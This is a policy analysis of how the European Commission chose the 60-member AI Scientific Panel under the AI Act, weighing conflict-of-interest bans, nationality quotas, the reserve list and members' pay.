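EMA can apply strict rules because it has more than 5,000 experts to choose from. The Commission needed 60 for its panel on AI, a much younger field, and people disagreed beforehand about whether there were enough qualified experts. ICCL expected no difficulty. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had wanted the code's chairs chosen on merit, thought the Commission would have to accept some ties to industry.

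### ICCL's case for excluding every conflict

In its September 2024 letter, ICCL warned of court challenges and complained that company money had reached think tanks and academia. It concluded that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest in this environment and had to keep conflicted experts off the panel. It expected the panel to lose little expertise as a result, because public money already supports the best academics.

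The legal risk is the strongest part of this argument, since the D&A Pharma judgment does not require a company to prove actual bias. But the Commission would still have to manage conflicts if it excluded conflicted applicants, because a member's interests can change during the term.

ICCL's argument that widespread company influence justifies total exclusion is weaker. If company money has reached much of academia, conflicts are harder to manage, but banning everyone who has one also excludes more people. ICCL took its rule that conflicts must be eliminated from a 2008 book by David Michaels about industry's attacks on science. A university toxicologist can often test a chemical without the manufacturer's help, but a researcher needs the company's permission to study an unreleased AI model, and free access to the model is itself an interest to declare. The strictest version of ICCL's rule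 could therefore exclude the outside testers who know most about new models.

The claim about public funding needs more support than ICCL gave it. The Commission needed academics who understand general-purpose models, have no disqualifying company ties and are willing to serve, and having a public grant doesn't show that a researcher meets any of these requirements. The European Research Council reports that AI accounts for a significant share of the proposals to its computer science panel, and it plans a separate panel for the fundamentals of AI. Europe evidently has many AI researchers who seek public money, but an expert on the mathematics of machine learning may know little about how criminals could use a chatbot to attack a power grid.

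### Zenner's case for an impartial group

Zenner wrote in Tech Policy Press in October 2025, about seven weeks after applications closed, that earlier EU expert groups had contained too many AI generalists, who were close to public service discussions but far from the technology. For the panel, he wanted people outside the AI companies who had tested advanced models, including some in their 20s and 30s, rather than "a panel of retirees".

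Such people often have "touchpoints with industry", he wrote, such as research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He considered this acceptable if a "decent number" of members had no such ties and the panel was "impartial as a group".

A current personal contract to red-team OpenAI's models would very probably breach the ban, so officials could use Zenner's standard only for ties that the ban leaves them to judge.

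He gave no figure for a "decent number", but the voting rules suggest at least 31 of the 60 members, because an alert needs 31 votes. If that many members have no ties to industry, they can send an alert without anyone else's support, and the others can't send one by themselves.

Drafting is harder to protect than voting. Under the European Commission's regulation, a rapporteur and two contributors may carry out each task. If 20 of the 60 members had ties to industry and the Commission picked three members at random for each task, the rapporteur would have ties in a third of tasks, and at least one of the three would have ties in about 71 per cent. Members with ties would form a majority of the drafting team in about 26 per cent of tasks, despite being only a third of the panel.

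Officials must consider conflicts when they choose experts, so they should appoint fewer people with conflicts than random selection would. But they also need people who know the subject, and if Zenner is right that the best experts often have ties, choosing for expertise will push these percentages up. After the D&A Pharma judgment, the Commission also cannot count on the rest of a team to offset one member's interest.

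Zenner's standard would work better if it were applied to each drafting team rather than to the panel as a whole. A rapporteur whose laboratory has a Google grant could work with two contributors who have no company funding, on a task that does not concern Google's models. This would keep most of the expertise Zenner wanted, and officials could apply the standard this way without changing the regulation.

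### Other views of who is qualified

ICCL and Zenner disagreed partly about what the panel needs to know. ICCL had in mind excellent academics across several fields, while Zenner wanted specialists in advanced AI. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee suggested the panel might also need expertise in ethics, law and behavioural science. A broader definition of expertise makes it easier to find 60 independent people, since a lawyer or ethicist probably depends less on a provider's money and models than someone who tests those models for a living.

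The European Commission leaned towards Zenner's view in its call for applications, which lists eight areas of expertise in general-purpose AI, including testing models, the risk of cyberattacks, protecting a provider's own systems against theft, and measuring the computing power used in training. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, but they had to show expertise in only one area, and some areas are broad enough for economists and human rights lawyers. Applicants could therefore qualify with far less skill at testing advanced models than the world's best have.

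The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) supports a seat for every European country and asks for contributors whose expertise complements the rapporteur's. Such contributors would help a small pool of experts cover more subjects, but the proposal does not address their independence.

The technology industry was concerned about a different kind of bias. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the industry association CCIA Europe asked for providers to have a right to object to the experts who evaluate their models. It argued that providers may know of an expert's ties to competitors, or of past litigation, when the Commission does not. It also wanted these experts to be independent of the Commission, and opposed taking them from the panel. The Commission granted a right to object but can still appoint panel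 members.

CCIA Europe's demand concerned evaluators, but it exposes a difficulty in ICCL's view that public funding is a reason to expect independent academics. A company under investigation could consider a professor whose laboratory depends on Commission grants too close to the Commission. If the Commission excluded everyone funded by companies or by the Commission itself, it would struggle to find experienced AI researchers in Europe.

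### How the 60 seats are divided

The European Commission's regulation reserves at least 48 of the 60 seats for nationals of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area, which are the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members. Nationals of other countries can hold at most 12 seats.

Switzerland is not in the EEA, so a Swiss expert takes one of the 12 seats for experts from outside the favoured countries. Zenner nonetheless included Switzerland among the favoured countries. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) is similarly imprecise, because it refers to all members of the European Free Trade Association, which include Switzerland.

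A count of the members on the European Commission's website gives this distribution:

| Nationality | Members per country | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 2 | 12 |
| The other 14 EU countries | 1 | 14 |
| Iceland, Norway | 1 | 2 |
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 2 | 6 |
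| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 1 | 5 |

The panel has 49 members from the EU and EEA, one more than the minimum, and 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Seven countries have reached the cap of three members. Of the 30 EU and EEA countries, only Liechtenstein has no member.

The rule of one to three members per country has two exceptions. It does not apply if a country has no applicant who meets the criteria, or if following it would prevent the Commission from covering the relevant areas of expertise. The second exception seems to address ACM's warning that the cap could exclude scarce specialists. But it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to appoint a fourth German, because a recital of the same regulation sets the limit of three "in any event". The requirement for 48 European members has no exception.

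Zenner blamed the quotas on the member states, which had to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a fully prepared expert, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions. The Commission still appointed someone from every EU country.

The guarantee of one seat can explain at most 16 appointments, because 16 countries have exactly one member. Where a country has two or three, the Commission appointed more than the guarantee required. The real number is almost certainly lower. For example, Ireland's only member is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom his colleagues nominated as chair, and he would very likely have been appointed without the guarantee.

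The cap on experts from any one country may have had a larger effect on the panel's quality. A candidate from a small country had to meet the criteria but did not have to be better than the fourth-best German or French applicant. The quotas can therefore lower the quality of the panel without admitting anyone unqualified. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how often a stronger applicant lost a place to a weaker one in this way, because the names of unsuccessful applicants are not public.

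### Passports and places of work

The quotas restrict the choice of experts less than they appear to, because they depend on nationality and not on where people work. ELLIS, a network of AI researchers, lists ten panel members with ties to it (ELLIS, 2026). Alessandro Abate works at Oxford and holds an Italian seat. Maksym Andriushchenko, a Ukrainian, and Sahar Abdelnabi, an Egyptian, work in Tübingen, Germany, but hold two of the 12 seats for the rest of the world.

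A European who moved to the United States to work on AI can fill a European seat, provided no AI provider employs them. Mantas Mazeika of CAIS, an American safety group, holds one of Lithuania's two seats. The pool includes European experts anywhere in the world, so it is considerably larger than the pool of experts working in Europe.

Balancing the panel by nationality also does little to spread the seats among institutions. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on the panel, holding seats for Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland. One research centre outside the EU has trained or employed more panel members than any EU country is allowed. This could mean that few places produce the expertise the Commission wanted, or that officials favoured candidates they had heard of.

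### Whether nationality limits the choice more than independence

The ban keeps a provider's current employees off the panel whatever their nationality. For people outside the companies, the nationality limit probably matters more than the ban. An American professor who has never taken company money must compete for 12 seats with experts from every country outside Europe, even though most leading models come from the United States and China.

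The Commission filled only 11 of those seats, so the ceiling still allowed one more outsider. It may have wanted a margin, since if the panel had exactly 48 European members and one left, 47 of the remaining 59 would be European, just under four-fifths.

The limit on non-European members could matter most in subjects where Europe has few specialists. Cassidy Nelson, an Australian, and Jassi Pannu, a Canadian, have both worked on biological risks. If the Commission needed three more non-European specialists like them, it could appoint only one before it had to replace other non-European members.

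If the Commission finds that the panel lacks expertise, it should relax the nationality rule before relaxing the ban. This would bring in university researchers and independent testers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom without weakening the panel's independence from providers. Relaxing the ban would bring in people with the most current knowledge of advanced models, but they would be advising on their employers or their employers' competitors.

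There are reasons to keep some form of quota. National authorities can ask the panel for help and may trust it more if their own country is represented. The Future of Life Institute also wanted Europeans to have the decisive say in votes. But a majority takes only 31 seats, so the Commission could reserve far fewer than 48 and still give Europeans that say.

### What the applications and appointments show

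Zenner reported "hundreds of applicants". Even 200 would mean more than three for each of the 60 places, the most that the regulation allows. The Commission filled all 60, so it did not face a severe shortage of people who met its criteria.

This supports ICCL less than it seems to, because the Commission found the 60 people under a rule that lets officials accept declared interests, whereas ICCL wanted any declared conflict to disqualify the applicant. A fairer test would be to count how many members' published declarations show support from an AI company in the past five years. If most show none, ICCL's optimism would look justified.

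The outcome fits Zenner's expectations in some respects. Besides the academic majority, the European Commission mentions members from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Several used to work for large providers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton were at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls was at Google DeepMind. These former employees give the panel some inside knowledge, although Brundage's is now more than two years old. He left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications closed, so a 12-month waiting period counted from the deadline would have excluded him.

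Ordinary administration and the work of balancing countries, genders and subjects probably account for much of the eight and a half months that the selection took. The European Commission took about as long to choose the Advisory Forum, which is open to company staff, and announced both bodies on the same day. The length of the selection therefore does not necessarily mean that officials had trouble finding suitable people.

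The best evidence of how many experts remain is a reserve list that the public cannot see. Under the regulation, the Commission must keep a list, for the panel's term, of applicants who meet the criteria but are not appointed. Its length would show how many more qualified and independent people were willing to serve. The Commission has to publish the names of appointed members, but it does not have to publish this list. It could publish the numbers by subject and nationality without naming anyone. Readers could then see, for example, whether it had 30 spare experts in testing models and none in computer security.

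The Commission also turns first to the reserve list when it has to replace a dismissed member. The Future of Life Institute objected to this in 2024, arguing that a new call would reach people who had more recent experience or had been too busy the first time. That is a fair point in a field that changes this fast. But the first selection took almost a year from the opening of the call to the appointments, which is nearly half of a two-year term. The final regulation allows a new call only "where necessary", which is sensible if the reserve list contains somebody suitable.

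Even a published reserve list would leave out everyone who never applied. The figures don't count an engineer who was unwilling to resign from Google before applying, or a consultant who read the call's wording on contracts literally and assumed that an old confidentiality agreement made them ineligible. A strict rule is most likely to lose people like these, so the number of applicants can't be used to measure how much expertise the ban excludes.

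The list of members also gives little information about the depth of expertise in each area. If every member specialised in one of the call's eight areas, each area would have seven or eight people on average, but the real spread is surely uneven. If an area had four specialists and two had to step aside, the other two could not fill a full team of a rapporteur and two contributors. The European Commission selected 20 organisations for its workshop on external evaluators, so the field of model testing is at least not tiny. There is no similar indication for narrower subjects, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

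### Pay and workload

Limited pay, rather than the independence rules, may explain any shortage of some kinds of expert on the panel. The European Commission pays members fees for assigned tasks, but otherwise offers only travel expenses and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, a subsistence allowance. Members are therefore not paid for attending meetings or commenting on drafts, or, it appears, for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

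According to the European Commission, the panel discussed its first work in November 2026 in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If each area led to one task with a full team, at most 15 of the 60 members would be paid.

These terms suit a professor with a permanent salary, or staff of a safety group that sees the panel's work as part of its mission. A freelance security specialist who charges by the day would lose money by taking part. The large share of academics on the panel may therefore result as much from the pay as from the ban on ties to providers.

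Applicants also had to commit without knowing how much time the work would take. Under the call, members are expected to attend meetings "systematically", do preparatory work and give each task the necessary effort, but the call contains no estimate of hours. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee had advised the Commission to describe the work in more detail before fixing the number of experts. An open-ended commitment may deter someone with a demanding job elsewhere more than having to declare interests would.

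The panel's workload has looked modest so far, with two regular meetings and one special meeting in the first six months, but it could grow quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's new powers took effect, so the AI Office has good reason to rely on the panel. National authorities can also ask for help, and the Commission must assign three members to each request the AI Office accepts. One accepted request a year from each of the 27 EU countries would create 81 assignments, more than one per member.

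The drafting of the code is some evidence that good experts will work without pay, since the unpaid chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. But Bengio was already an established professor, and work on the code offered unusual influence. The younger testers whom Zenner wanted on the panel can less easily afford to work unpaid.

The Commission could test how much pay matters when it recruits the next panel, whose term should begin around June 2028. It could publish an estimate of the hours and pay all members for meetings and preparation, while leaving the ban as it is. If more specialists from outside universities then applied, that would probably mean low pay or uncertainty about the workload had kept some of them away the first time. Unlike a weaker ban, this change would not bring anyone currently employed by a provider onto the panel.
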